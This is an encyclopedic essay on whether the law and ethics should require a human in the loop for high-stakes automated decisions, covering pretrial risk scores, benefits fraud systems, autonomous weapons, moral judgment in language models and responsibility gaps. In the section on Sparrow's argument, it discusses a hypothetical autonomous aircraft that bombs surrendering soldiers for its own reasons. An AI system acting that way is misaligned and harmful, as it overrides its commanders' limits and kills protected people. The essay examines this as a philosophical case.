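# Moral and legal requirements for a human in the loop in high-stakes decisions

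## What is a human in the loop, and which decisions are meant?

A human in the loop is a person who must make or approve a decision before an automated process can put it into effect. The "loop" comes from control engineering, where signals travel from sensors to a controller, then to the machinery and back, and an operator can be part of that circuit. Lawmakers and companies now use the phrase for decisions about people, such as whether a defendant goes free before trial, whether a family receives a benefit, which patient gets treatment first, or whether a weapon fires. Crootof, Kaminski and Price reported in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that more than forty government policies in the United States called for human oversight or involvement in algorithmic decisions.

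### In, on and out of the loop

Suppose the police have just booked a defendant into jail. A program uses facts about the case and the defendant's criminal record to score the risk that the defendant, if released, will miss a court date or be arrested again. A judge could consider the score and the charges, then decide whether to release the defendant. The court could instead adopt a rule that defendants with low scores go free at six in the evening unless a judge objects before then. Or the jail could hold and release people based on the score alone, without anyone reviewing the case.

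The judge who reads the score and rules is in the loop, because nothing happens to the defendant until the judge acts. The score is then decision support, meaning a score, recommendation or other machine output that a person weighs before deciding. The judge with the evening deadline is on the loop, meaning that the machine acts by default while a person watches and can intervene. If the jail acts on the score alone, people are out of the loop. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) draws the same distinctions and adds "human in command", for people who determine what the system does at a high level. A reviewer in or on the loop overrides the machine by rejecting or changing its output.

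Kentucky uses a risk score to decide some pretrial releases without a judge and to inform judges in the rest. According to *Kentucky Pretrial Services Overview* (Darcy, 2026), court staff calculate a Public Safety Assessment, which measures the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again. Under a protocol that became mandatory in January 2017, staff release low- and moderate-risk defendants charged with a nonviolent, nonsexual misdemeanor without calling a judge. For all other defendants, staff must call a judge within 24 hours of booking and pass on the citation, the criminal history and the scores. The state statute, as published by FindLaw, requires the judge to consider the assessment and to release low-risk defendants without money up front. The American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform* found in 2018 that the median judge overruled the default associated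 with the score about two-thirds of the time for low- and moderate-risk defendants. The release rate for these defendants rose by 4 percentage points after the assessment became mandatory, when full compliance would have raised it by 37.

It is less obvious whether anyone is in the loop when Kentucky releases a defendant without a judge. A staff member decides whether the criteria apply, but the score and the protocol have already determined whether this defendant ought to go free. Crootof and colleagues make the same point about elevators, where every passenger is in the loop if the task includes choosing the floor, but nobody is if the task is only moving the car up and down. Anyone who demands a human in the loop therefore has to specify which decision they mean.

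### Constituting a decision and correcting one

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, replace the loop metaphor with a causal test of whether the process would still produce a decision that takes effect if the person were removed. If it would not, the person's contribution constitutes the decision, and the person is in the loop, which Baum and Laux call being a "gate". If it would, and the person could only have stopped or changed the result, the contribution is corrective, and the person is on the loop, or a "switch".

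A system has a human in the loop if a person must approve its decision, but not if the person can only veto it. An influential engineering scale of automation, which Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000, puts these on neighboring levels. At one level, the computer carries out its suggestion only if the human approves, and at the next level up, it does so unless the human objects within a limited time. Suppose a computer recommends releasing a defendant with a low risk score, but the judge is ill or has forty other files to read. The defendant stays in jail if the judge has to approve the release, but goes home if the judge only has a veto.

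Corrective control also depends on timing. A supervisor who can halt an output before it takes effect can change the result for the person concerned. If an auditor reads the logs a month later, that person may already have spent the month in jail, and the audit can change only how the system treats later cases.

Neither position guarantees that the person thinks about the decision. A clerk who must click "approve" on every file is in the loop, even if the clicking is routine. Baum and Laux reserve the word "oversight" for someone on the loop whose preparation and position allow them to monitor the process and intervene, so that the risks from the system fall substantially. The clerk does not do this. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) adopts the distinction and concludes that an approval step passed as a matter of routine "supplies no oversight at all". In *AI Agents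 Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe how this happens to users of AI agents, programs that carry out many steps of a task by themselves. The agent repeatedly asks for permission, and the user develops "approval fatigue" and stops paying close attention to the requests.

Part of Baum and Laux's conclusion follows from how they define oversight. A judge who studies every file and rules on it controls the outcomes at least as firmly as a monitor would, whether or not we call that oversight. They accept that one person can both run a process and oversee it, but they worry that the person who runs it loses the critical distance needed to check the system.

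Other writers define these terms differently. Crootof and colleagues count anyone involved in a particular decision as in the loop, including people whose only role was to be able to intervene and people with too little power to affect the decision, because lawmakers do install such people. *Metis AI* (2026) uses "constitutive" more narrowly than Baum and Laux do, for a person who performs the task with the machine as analytical support. In its terms, a person who approves or rejects a finished recommendation is only supervising. The distinction matters because a judge can sign a draft ruling without forming the view of the case that writing one would require, and the usual definition of a human in the loop covers both.

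Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, would drop the "human in the loop" metaphor for most deployed decision systems. They argue that these systems have no loop, because the result of a decision about a person does not normally flow back to the source of the information. This objection is minor, since few readers take the loop literally. They also make the serious complaint that suppliers and commentators use the phrase to reassure the public without disclosing what the human does. Laws differ in how much they require beyond a person's presence.

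### High-stakes decisions

A high-stakes decision is one that seriously affects someone's life, health, liberty, livelihood or legal position. Examples include sentencing a defendant, withdrawing a disability benefit, rationing intensive care and choosing a target in war. A film recommendation is not high-stakes, however sophisticated the system that makes it.

Some decisions are more serious than others, and Canada's federal government has tried to measure how serious they are. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire that departments must complete when they automate administrative decisions, sorts systems into four levels. Its questions cover effects on rights, health and economic interests, how long those effects last and how reversible they are. The 2023 text of the Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* associates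 the lowest level with effects that are "reversible and brief" and the highest with those that are "irreversible and perpetual". At the upper two levels, a human must make the final decision.

The questionnaire also gives points for features of the project, the algorithm and the data, so it measures the risk of automating a decision as well as how serious the decision is. A decision that scored the maximum for type and impact would get 60 of the 169 available points, or about 36 percent. Unless the other answers added enough points to raise its level, it would fall in the second level, which does not require a human to take part.

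Irreversibility matters because it removes the usual remedy for a bad decision, which is correcting it on appeal. A wrongly refused payment can still be made later with interest, but compensation for a wrongful prison term is only a substitute for the lost time.

Many of these decisions also depend on contested values. A risk score can estimate the chance that a defendant will miss a court date. But reasonable people disagree about how high that chance must be before a court may jail someone it has not convicted, and more data would not settle the question. Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that machines decide in a fundamentally different way from humans, and that the difference is especially pronounced when a decision requires a moral or value judgment.

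The decision-maker's coercive power also matters. Unlike a bank customer, who can often try another bank, a defendant cannot choose another court, and the state will use force if the defendant tries to leave. Crootof and colleagues observe that dignity gives little reason to require a human decision when an automated defense system shoots down a missile, since the missile has no claim to one. The interception may still be grave and irreversible, but its target is not a person under the decision-maker's power, which helps explain why the debate about weapons concentrates on human targets.

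### What the person is there to do

Crootof and colleagues ask what purpose lawmakers want the human to serve, and they list nine roles, several of which one person may fill. They take no side on whether machines should make such decisions.

| Role | Task | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors, fit a general recommendation to one case, or counter bias | A doctor knows that the patient refuses the blood transfusions that a risk estimate assumes |
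| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails | A pilot takes the controls from a faulty autopilot |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision | An official explains a refusal of parole |
| Dignitary | Protect the person affected from treatment as an object | A judge hears the defendant before passing sentence |
| Accountability | Bear legal or moral responsibility | A physician has the final word over diagnostic software |
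| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something about automation | A reviewer fills a post that exists to tick a box |
| Friction | Slow the process down | A trader must approve each high-speed trade |
| Warm body | Keep a human job in existence | A driver stays aboard an automated truck |
| Interface | Help people deal with the system | A clerk types a customer's answers into a program |

Correcting errors is the most familiar of these roles, and a notorious case in Michigan shows what can happen when no human does it. The state's unemployment agency ran a program called MIDAS that, without human involvement, flagged people for fraud, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that often went unread, charged those who did not answer and began to take money from their wages and tax refunds. A later audit found an error rate of 93 percent. Where a person had reviewed the case, 44 percent of the fraud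 findings were wrong, which is still a high error rate. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap between the rates is not an exact measure of what the reviewers contributed. After a class action, the state agreed to involve a human in every fraud determination.

A reviewer who corrects errors needs the power to change the result, while one who justifies decisions needs to understand how the machine reached its output but doesn't need the power to change it. A person with neither that power nor that understanding can still be liable, meaning legally required to pay or face punishment for a harm. Crootof and colleagues borrow the term "liability sponge" for an employee who has no power over the decision but takes the blame simply by being present.

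So a person well suited to one role may be useless in another. *Strange Loops*, by Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser, examines arrangements in which humans only appear to be involved. One example is a clerk at a motor vehicle office who answers every complaint by saying that the computer allows nothing else. The clerk can deal with the public and take the blame, but can't correct anything. A judge may show a defendant respect by listening patiently, yet be unable to tell that the defendant's risk score is based on someone else's criminal record. A person who must approve trades one by one is there to slow trading down, but slowness can be fatal in a driver who is given control of a car milliseconds before a crash.

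A human who is in the loop for one role can also appear to be there for another. Professionals who want to keep their jobs have a reason to say they correct errors, and sometimes they do. Just Tech's *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* (2026) reports that American unions and labor advocates regard human-in-the-loop laws as a vital protection against job loss. Protecting jobs is a legitimate aim, but it gives no assurance to the patient or defendant affected by the decision. A legislature concerned only with accuracy could demand better algorithms instead of a human in the loop.

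A reviewer with the right powers may still fail to use them. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it or despite one's own evidence against it. Examples are a radiologist who sees a shadow on a scan but dismisses it because the software reported nothing, and a caseworker who accepts the output without opening the file. Mitchell and colleagues list automation bias among several biases that impede oversight, including anchoring, in which people who see a machine's answer before forming their own are drawn toward it. Automation bias is only a tendency, and the Kentucky judges often overruled their score. Experiments have to establish how strong the bias is in a given setting.

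### Grounds for requiring a human

The case for a human in high-stakes decisions rests partly on accuracy and partly on what Brennan-Marquez and colleagues call "non-accuracy-related values". One argument is that people improve decisions by catching mistakes that machines make. Another is that some decisions call for moral judgment, which a machine may be unable to exercise. A third is that when a decision does serious harm, someone should be fairly answerable for it. The last is that respect for the person affected may require another human being's attention.

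## Does a moral decision need a mind that understands the reasons?

The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum held that people should not give computers certain tasks, even if computers can do them. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1960s, he had written ELIZA, a program whose best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. Berry (2023) recounts in *The Limits of Computation* that ELIZA searched each sentence for keywords and replied mostly with questions that repeated the user's own words. Users still became emotionally involved with it, which startled Weizenbaum.

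Weizenbaum (1976), in *Computer Power and Human Reason*, distinguishes deciding from choosing. Deciding is calculation, so a computer can in principle do it. Choosing comes from judgment, which takes in emotions and other things that can't be reduced to numbers. In this sense, a court only decides when it adds up points for earlier convictions and reads the prison term off a chart, while a judge has to choose when considering whether prison would do this defendant or anyone else any good.

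Berry's *Judging Computation* (2024) reproduces a passage in which Weizenbaum concedes that computers can make judicial decisions and may get some of them right, but "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept". Better accuracy would therefore not have changed his mind. In the same passage, he also gives the reason that "we do not now have any ways of making computers wise", which would no longer apply if someone built a wise machine. A permanent objection needs an argument that no machine could ever decide such cases on an acceptable basis.

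### Moral judgment and rules

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, tried to give objections to autonomous weapon systems that would hold however good the technology became. Once activated, such systems select targets and apply force without further human intervention. Danaher (2015), in *Should we stop killer robots*, sets out their opening argument. It holds that because programmers build machines out of step-by-step instructions, a machine can exercise moral judgment only if someone can write moral judgment down as a complete set of rules. Nobody can do that, the argument goes, so a machine cannot exercise moral judgment.

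The idea that good judgment takes more than following rules is old. Aristotle observes in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that laws have to be general, and that a general law will give the wrong result in some cases. Equity means correcting the law in such a case by ruling as the legislator would have ruled if present. Aristotle compares it to the lead ruler that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to fit the shape of the stone. John McDowell's "Virtue and Reason" (1979) makes a similar claim about morality as a whole, that mechanically applying any moral code, however subtle, will sometimes strike us as wrong. Jonathan Dancy goes further and denies that moral judgment relies on general principles at all, a view known as particularism.

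Suppose a sentencing code adds a year for each prior conviction, and a defendant's prior convictions were all for sleeping in doorways. The drafters could add an exception for offenses that result from homelessness, but the next defendant might have slept in doorways to watch for empty houses. Anyone who can tell when each exception should apply already has the judgment that the drafters wanted the code to replace.

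Purves and colleagues do not need to accept Dancy's extreme view, because defenders of moral principles also leave room for judgment. Mill thought that every rule of conduct needs exceptions. W. D. Ross listed basic duties but left people to form a considered opinion about which one prevails when two conflict.

The premise about machines is weaker. Danaher objects that a programmer need not state any moral principles if the machine infers its own from a large set of sample cases. Large language models learn most of what they can do from human writing. Such a model still runs as a program, but the program's steps specify arithmetic, and nobody has written a rule about theft or homelessness into them. McDowell's claim concerns rules that a person could state and apply, so it does not rule out a physical process, in a brain or a computer, that sorts cases as a wise person would.

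Purves and colleagues also rely on the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who doubted that a list of instructions could ever reproduce the tacit knowledge behind human decisions. His doubt applies better to hand-written programs than to systems that learn patterns nobody has spelled out. Purves and colleagues mention several things that moral judgment could require instead of rules, namely consciousness, practical wisdom and the ability to bring principles and intuitions into balance, but they don't choose between them. If the requirement is consciousness, the point about rules is unnecessary, and their claim is that moral judgment needs a conscious mind.

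### How language models compare with people

Researchers can at least test whether learned systems judge cases as people do. Jiang and colleagues trained a model called Delphi on 1.75 million human moral judgments, most of them from educated crowd workers in the United States. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Delphi handled small changes of context better than earlier models. The survey also describes a 2024 comparison of language models' answers with those from the Moral Machine, an online study in which people from 230 countries said what a driverless car should do in a moral dilemma. Larger models came close to the average human preferences but exaggerated them, so that where people leaned one way, the models almost always chose that way. If 60 percent of judges would imprison a certain kind of offender, a model that had learned and exaggerated their preference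 might imprison nearly all such offenders.

Agreement with the majority is a poor test of moral judgment, since the majority can be wrong. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) takes up a distinction that Haas and colleagues drew earlier in the year between moral performance, which is producing acceptable answers, and moral competence, which is producing them for morally appropriate reasons. Testing only the answers leads to what they call the facsimile problem, in which a model may imitate the surface of moral reasoning without having any stable commitments. ELIZA's users faced a crude version of this problem. The University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of Haas's co-authors works, gives organ transplant allocation as an example of a task for which a model's competence would have to be established first.

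Several studies have therefore examined the reasoning as well as the verdict. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy, Guyot and colleagues (2025) compared models with members of the public and professional philosophers. They suspected that the usual tests overstate models' ability by pointing out which features of a case matter, so they wrote new scenarios that hide those features among irrelevant details.

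*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) says recent work had mostly concluded that models reason poorly about morality, but it reports better results. The researchers added irrelevant details, distracting text or earlier chat messages to a set of moral cases and checked whether a model still identified the same morally relevant features. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) argues that open-ended questions had not drawn out everything models could offer. When leading models instead wrote rubrics, which list the points a good analysis of a case should cover, they included 83 to 89 percent of the considerations in human-written rubrics. The models' rubrics also contained at least 2.26 times as many unique relevant considerations.

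These percentages measure whether a model notices the relevant considerations, not whether it gives each the right weight, as a judge must after hearing both sides. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which models assigned blame in everyday disputes from Reddit. Minor rewording made little difference. But changing the story's point of view, or whether the model gave its verdict before or after its explanation, shifted the blame systematically even though the moral evidence stayed the same. Most of the instability was in borderline cases, where people most want good judgment. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman reported in 2012 that the order in which professional philosophers read moral dilemmas also affected their verdicts.

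People can't reliably tell from written reasons whether a person or a language model wrote them. In *A moral Turing test* (2026), participants read justifications for moral and other choices and guessed which of the two had written each one. They did better than chance but were right less than 75 percent of the time.

The evidence is enough to refute the view that a machine without written moral rules must be unable to recognize moral considerations. It does not show that a machine is morally competent if moral competence takes more than handling those considerations well. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a strong sense of moral competence that applies only to agents capable of motivation, responsibility and concern for others, and current models have no moral competence in this sense.

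### Acting for the right reasons

Purves and colleagues also argue that anyone who makes life-and-death decisions must act for the right reasons, and that a machine does not act for reasons at all. This argument would apply even to a machine that always did the right thing. They take the requirement of right reasons from just war theory, which traditionally requires a right intention of those who go to war, and extend it to the conduct of each soldier.

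Purves and colleagues support this claim with two invented soldiers, whom Madock (2024) also discusses in *Robot warfare*. The racist soldier fights in a just war and kills only legitimate targets, but does so out of hatred. The sociopathic soldier obeys the laws of war just as carefully, but never sees harm to someone as a reason against an act. Purves and colleagues expect us to find it wrong to send either man to war. They think an autonomous weapon is like the sociopath, because it does what a good soldier would do but recognizes no moral reason to do it.

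Purves and colleagues draw on accounts in which a person who acts for a reason must believe that something counts in favor of the act, or at least find it salient when thinking about the act. They deny that AI has such attitudes. In *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler (2025) also concludes that the language models of the time lacked the mental states needed for intentional action, but allows that a future system could be a moral agent.

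The claim that right reasons are required is harder to defend. A judge might detest a defendant and enjoy sending him to prison, but impose exactly the sentence that the law and the facts support. An appeal court might order a new hearing, since nobody should trust such a judge to get the sentence right. If a fair-minded judge then imposes the same sentence, it would be odd to say that the defendant should have received a different one the first time.

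Scanlon (2008), in *Moral Dimensions*, argues that whether an act is permissible rarely depends on the agent's own reasons for doing it. Those reasons determine what he calls the act's meaning, its significance for the people involved. Lillehammer (2010), in *Scanlon on Intention and Permissibility*, recounts the example of a Mafioso who pays for a meal merely to show off. The Mafioso shows the host no respect, but permissibility requires only that he pay the bill. Gibbard, in *Shoulds and Shouldn'ts*, imagines a tyrant who spares an innocent man from torture for the sake of good publicity. Nobody would tell the tyrant to go ahead with the torture because his motive for stopping was bad. If Scanlon is right, officials who use a machine to reach the correct decision may act permissibly even though the machine has no motives.

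Scanlon does allow that motives sometimes affect whether an act is permissible, and his exceptions help explain why the two soldiers disturb us. One exception is that motives predict conduct. A soldier who kills out of hatred may well shoot prisoners once no officer is watching, and we find this hard to forget even in a story where he obeys every rule. We might similarly worry that a machine is unreliable, but that is a matter for testing. Motives also matter when other people rely on them. A defendant who pleads with a judge assumes that the plea could move the judge, and a court that secretly left the sentence to a program would be exploiting that mistake. But the court could end the deception by telling the defendant about the program.

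Lillehammer thinks Scanlon goes too far. If I reveal your embarrassing failure to your friends purely to humiliate you, my purpose is part of what I did and seems enough to explain why it was wrong. Punishment may be similar. If punishing people means condemning what they did, a machine that condemns nothing cannot punish anyone, even if it sets the right number of years. This argument would cover fewer decisions than Purves and colleagues need, because a hospital can ration a drug without expressing anything.

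Part of their own reply is to limit the claim. They say the lack of right reasons always counts against an autonomous weapon, but other considerations can outweigh it, for example if the weapon made far fewer mistakes than soldiers do. They deny that motives stop mattering when soldiers act in an official capacity, since we still care about a police officer's intentions on duty. They also think that, although some sociopaths inevitably get into armies, it is much worse for a state to recruit them as a matter of policy.

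With that concession, the argument is more plausible but no longer shows that a human must decide. Danaher imagines a soldier with sound moral judgment who picks the wrong target 20 percent of the time, and a machine with no moral judgment that does so 5 percent of the time. Anyone who prefers the soldier has to explain why the soldier's better reasons justify the extra deaths. Real soldiers may not have better reasons. Young (2022), in *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?*, argues that, considering only reasons for acting, a weapon that cannot act for the wrong ones is preferable to troops who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right ones.

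Madock tries to refute the argument outright by imagining a war fought only between robots, in a zone without civilians, whose result both sides respect. The robots would have no reasons for what they did, yet such a war seems permissible. The objection fails because the argument's requirement applies to matters of life and death, and nobody's life is at stake when one robot destroys another.

Even if someone must act for the right reasons, that person need not approve each use of force. Dombrovszki (2021), in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, suggests that it may be enough for commanders to give their orders with the right intention. Burri, quoted in *A case for "killer robots"*, says a conscientious officer would deploy autonomous weapons only where the weapons can identify conditions that make lethal force permissible, so the officer would exercise moral judgment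 in choosing the setting.

The argument also may not apply beyond weapons. Driverless cars may have to choose whom to hit, but Purves and colleagues treat them differently because cars have a peaceful purpose and rarely face such choices. A program that rationed intensive care would also have a peaceful purpose, but it would face life-and-death choices every day. Purves and colleagues do say that any AI system should have to meet a high bar before it makes morally serious decisions.

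Adding a person does not guarantee that a decision is made for the right reasons. A clerk who approves a recommendation without opening the file has not acted on the considerations that justify it, even if the recommendation is correct. If a moral decision needs a mind that understands the reasons, a rule must require the person to weigh the case, not merely approve the recommendation.

Semler offers a different reason to keep moral decisions in human hands, based on what the decision-makers themselves would lose. Semler imagines a future of "moral shrinking", in which people leave all their moral decisions to accurate machines. Semler thinks they would lose something valuable even if every outcome were good, because moral action is worth something in itself and because people who stop making hard decisions lose the skill. That is a reason for a society not to hand over every moral decision,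 but a poor reason to give a particular patient a worse decision so that the doctor can exercise moral judgment.

### Mercy and compassion

Weizenbaum also thought that computers would always lack compassion. This suggests a separate argument, because mercy differs from good judgment about what people deserve. A judge who shortens a sentence because the law didn't account for something in the case is practicing equity, and gives the defendant what justice requires. A merciful judge accepts that the defendant deserves the full sentence but imposes less, perhaps because the defendant is dying. A machine that gave all defendants exactly what they deserved would be just but would never show mercy.

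A programmer could easily make a machine lenient, for instance by having it halve the sentence of anyone with a terminal illness. Prisoners would welcome the shorter sentences, but this leniency may not be mercy if mercy requires someone who feels for the prisoner. Jenkins and Purves (2016), in *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI*, find it plausible that robots will lack empathy and other capacities that human moral decisions depend on.

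But even if only a human can be merciful, that doesn't mean a human has to make the original decision. A governor can commute a sentence that a court has passed, and an official could do the same with a sentence set by a machine. That official would be on the loop, with an override that could only make sentences more lenient. An official who pities some kinds of defendant more than others could still use this power unfairly. The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh regards freedom from bias as a reason to prefer robots as administrators and enforcers of the law.

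An official's power to commute sentences helps only the prisoners whose cases reach that official. Prisoners who cannot write a petition may never get a hearing, while a judge who passes every sentence has to consider every defendant. This is a reason to keep a human in the loop in sentencing, unless the official reviews every case without waiting for a petition.

In war there may be no later chance to show mercy. In his memoir *Good-Bye to All That*, Robert Graves recalls looking through a telescopic sight and seeing a German soldier taking a bath. Graves disliked the idea of shooting a naked man, so he handed the rifle to a sergeant, who fired and hit the soldier. The laws of war did not forbid the shot, so a weapon that followed them perfectly could have fired it too. Only someone able to intervene at that moment could have spared him. A person with a veto over the weapon could have done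 so if there was enough time to use it.

The argument from mercy is much weaker where leniency toward one person harms another. A surgeon who gives a liver to one patient out of pity takes it from the patient who was next in line. So the argument gives some support for human power over punishment and killing, but hardly any for having a human decide how to ration medical care.

### If a machine could understand moral reasons

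Philosophers disagree about what it would take for a machine to understand moral reasons. In *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers*, Alrawashdeh (2023) argues that we know torture is wrong partly because we have felt pain, and that a computer without consciousness or feelings could know moral facts only superficially. Semler argues that moral agency does not require consciousness, although a being without it could not play every role in the moral community. If Alrawashdeh is right, no score on a test of moral reasoning could show that an unconscious machine understood moral reasons. On Semler's view, evidence about how a system responds to moral reasons is relevant to whether it is a moral agent.

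Neither of Purves and colleagues' arguments would apply to a machine that understood the reasons, since it could exercise moral judgment and act for the right reasons. They accept this, and suggest that if an AI were an excellent moral agent, we might be required to hand all our moral decisions over to it. People could still have other grounds for wanting a human to decide, such as having someone to hold responsible.

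Madock doubts that a machine capable of human-level moral reasoning would be of much use in war. On this view, such a machine deserves full moral consideration, so sending it into battle would be like sending a human soldier, and armies want robots precisely because robots are not owed that consideration. This inference is too quick, because being able to reason about harm is different from being able to suffer it, and a machine might understand why pain is bad without feeling any. Alrawashdeh would deny that this is possible, and anyone who agrees with Alrawashdeh would have to worry about the machine's welfare as soon as it could reason morally at a human level.

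## Who is responsible when a machine decides?

During a severe flu season, a hospital has more pneumonia patients than intensive-care beds. A program ranks the patients by how much each would benefit from a bed, and the staff follow the ranking without reviewing it. The program puts a woman with asthma last, and she dies on a general ward. An inquiry later finds that she belonged near the top. The program had learned from old records that pneumonia patients with asthma seldom die, but those patients had survived because doctors sent them straight to intensive care. The hospital is fictional, but in 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues described a real model that had learned the same pattern.

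The woman's husband asks who is responsible for her death. One reason people want a human in the loop is so that this question has an answer.

### Cause, blame, answerability and liability

The husband could mean several things. He may only want to know what caused the death, and a program can be a cause just as a storm can. He may want to know whether anyone is blameworthy, so that it would be fair to resent or condemn them. He may want to know who is answerable, meaning someone he is entitled to ask for the reasons behind the decision, even if those reasons are good. Or he may want to know who is liable and has to pay.

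Causing harm, being to blame for it and being legally liable for it usually go together. Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), gives the example of a drunk driver who injures a pedestrian. The driver caused the injury, is to blame for it, and must pay compensation and go to prison. When a machine does the harm, a program may have caused a patient's death, while the hospital's insurer pays for it and nobody is to blame. Writers also disagree about which sense of responsibility matters. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* notes that some ask who deserves punishment, while others ask who must explain and justify what happened.

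Philosophers traditionally hold that blame requires control and knowledge. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* illustrates this with a driver whose car loses a wheel. A driver who has the car checked regularly and could not have foreseen the problem is not to blame for the damage. But a driver who never had the car checked can't plead ignorance, because the knowledge condition also covers what people ought to have found out.

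A responsibility gap arises when a machine causes serious harm and it would be unfair to hold anyone morally responsible for it.

### Machines that learn

The idea of a responsibility gap goes back to *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004). Matthias starts with ordinary devices, where the manufacturer transfers control to the user through the instructions. Someone who burns down a house with a candle is at fault, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is at fault. Occasionally nobody is at fault, as when a technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. We call this an accident, and society bears the loss.

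Matthias thinks machines that learn will make such cases common, because programmers have gradually lost control over what they build. A programmer who writes every instruction can find and correct any mistake. A neural network stores what it has learned across a large matrix of numbers, and Matthias thought people could discover it only by testing how the network behaves. Researchers can now read some of it from the numbers, but far from all. Some machines also keep learning by trial and error after they enter service, so they have to make mistakes to improve. Matthias imagines an elevator of this kind that leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The manufacturer might be able to prove that waiting times will eventually approach the best possible average, but could not have predicted or prevented this wait.

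The hospital's developers are harder to excuse. Specialists have known about the asthma problem since 2015, so a developer who never looked for it was careless. To get a responsibility gap, we have to change the case so that the woman died even though everyone did their job. Suppose the developers looked for every known problem, including that one, but the program went wrong because of an interaction among forty measurements that no reasonable test would have exposed. Suppose also that the hospital studied the test results and had good reason to think the program ranked patients better than its doctors did.

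Matthias concludes that society must either give up learning machines, which he considers unrealistic, or find a way to deal with the responsibility gap. He rejects the suggestion that statistics could help. Even if we know that 97 percent of elevators run almost perfectly, he says, this doesn't guarantee against errors and so doesn't settle who is responsible for one. He rejects the suggestion too quickly, since people are often responsible for taking a risk whose size they know.

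### Sparrow's argument

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, turned the problem into an argument against a whole class of weapons. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms and clearly want to surrender. The aircraft has not malfunctioned or mistaken its target. It has reasons of its own, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. If a human pilot had done this, we would try the pilot for a war crime. The argument runs as follows:

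1. A war is just only if it is possible to hold someone responsible for the deaths in it, especially the deaths of civilians.
2. It is therefore wrong to use a weapon that by its nature typically makes this impossible.
3. It would be unfair to hold the programmers of a highly autonomous weapon responsible for the deaths it chooses to cause.
4. It would be unfair to hold the commander responsible for them.
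5. The weapon itself cannot be responsible.
6. So it is wrong to use such weapons.

Sparrow defends the first premise by appealing to respect. If nobody accepts responsibility for killing our enemies, he says, we treat them "like vermin". Their relatives are entitled to know who is responsible for the deaths and what that person's reasons were. He adds that armies would behave much worse if nobody could prosecute war crimes. The second premise applies only to weapons that regularly leave nobody to blame, since accidents do so in any war.

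Programmers would be responsible if they had been negligent. But they may have warned the buyer that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong target. An autonomous system can also make choices that its programmers did not predict or encourage. Sparrow compares blaming programmers for these choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

The commander is a more plausible candidate. We hold officers responsible when artillery shells land off target, because they accepted that risk when they gave the order to fire. Sparrow agrees that this reasoning covers a merely unpredictable weapon, but he denies that it extends to one that really chooses its own targets, because the commander's orders then influence what the weapon does without determining it.

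Sparrow assumes that a machine, like any other being, can be responsible only if we could punish it, and that punishment requires suffering. Docking a robot's wages or destroying it would be punishment only if the robot suffered in a way that could move us to sympathy, and if we would owe it compensation if it turned out to be innocent. A robot like that would be a person, so Sparrow, like Madock, thinks sending it to war would defeat the purpose of building it.

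Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers. Children make their own decisions, so the adults who send them to fight do not fully control them, but the children understand too little to deserve punishment. An army that uses autonomous weapons wrongs the people they kill if it refuses to blame its officers, and is unfair to the officers if it does blame them.

The argument applies only to machines that are too autonomous to count as tools but not developed enough to count as persons. In 2007, Sparrow thought existing weapons were still tools. The hospital's program is probably a tool too, even if it is hard to predict, because it has no goals beyond the ranking the hospital asked for.

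Medicine also has no obvious equivalent of the first premise. Some drugs kill a few patients through reactions nobody could foresee, and we don't think doctors must stop prescribing them just because nobody is to blame for those deaths. A defender of Sparrow could reply that a drug reaction does not choose between patients, whereas the program gave the woman's bed to someone else. That certainly strengthens the husband's demand to know why, but he is demanding an explanation, and someone may be able to give him one without being to blame.

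### When people want to punish and nobody deserves it

Danaher thinks everyday robots will produce a retribution gap. He cites evidence that people in all known societies punish wrongdoers, even when doing so leaves them worse off, and match the punishment to how blameworthy the offender is. As robots do more, they will cause more harm, and people will look for a culprit. The robots will lack the mental states that guilt requires. Their makers will neither have intended the harm nor been reckless about it, and any remaining blame will be spread thinly over a large team. Punishing the company is unlikely to satisfy anyone. After the 2008 financial crisis, the public wanted individual bankers to suffer and was not content with fines for the banks.

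Danaher considers the objection that people who believe in retribution want the guilty to suffer, so if nobody is guilty, nobody is escaping justice. He accepts this, but says the problem is what people will do with their unsatisfied desire for retribution. They may make scapegoats of people who don't deserve it, or lose faith in a legal system that punishes nobody. Manufacturers could also exploit the desire. In one experiment he discusses, people blamed a delivery robot more when it was more autonomous and less when it explained what it was doing, so a company could deflect blame from itself by selling robots that act independently and explain little. Danaher sees one possible benefit in that the public might be more willing to listen to opponents of retribution.

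A related argument is that only a moral agent can wrong someone. P. F. Strawson pointed out in "Freedom and Resentment" (1962) that someone who steps on my hand by accident may hurt me as much as someone who does it out of contempt, but I will resent only the second person. Resentment makes sense toward a being that owed us some regard and failed to show it. If a program cannot owe anyone regard, it harmed the woman without wronging her, and in the careful version of the case her husband has nobody to resent or forgive.

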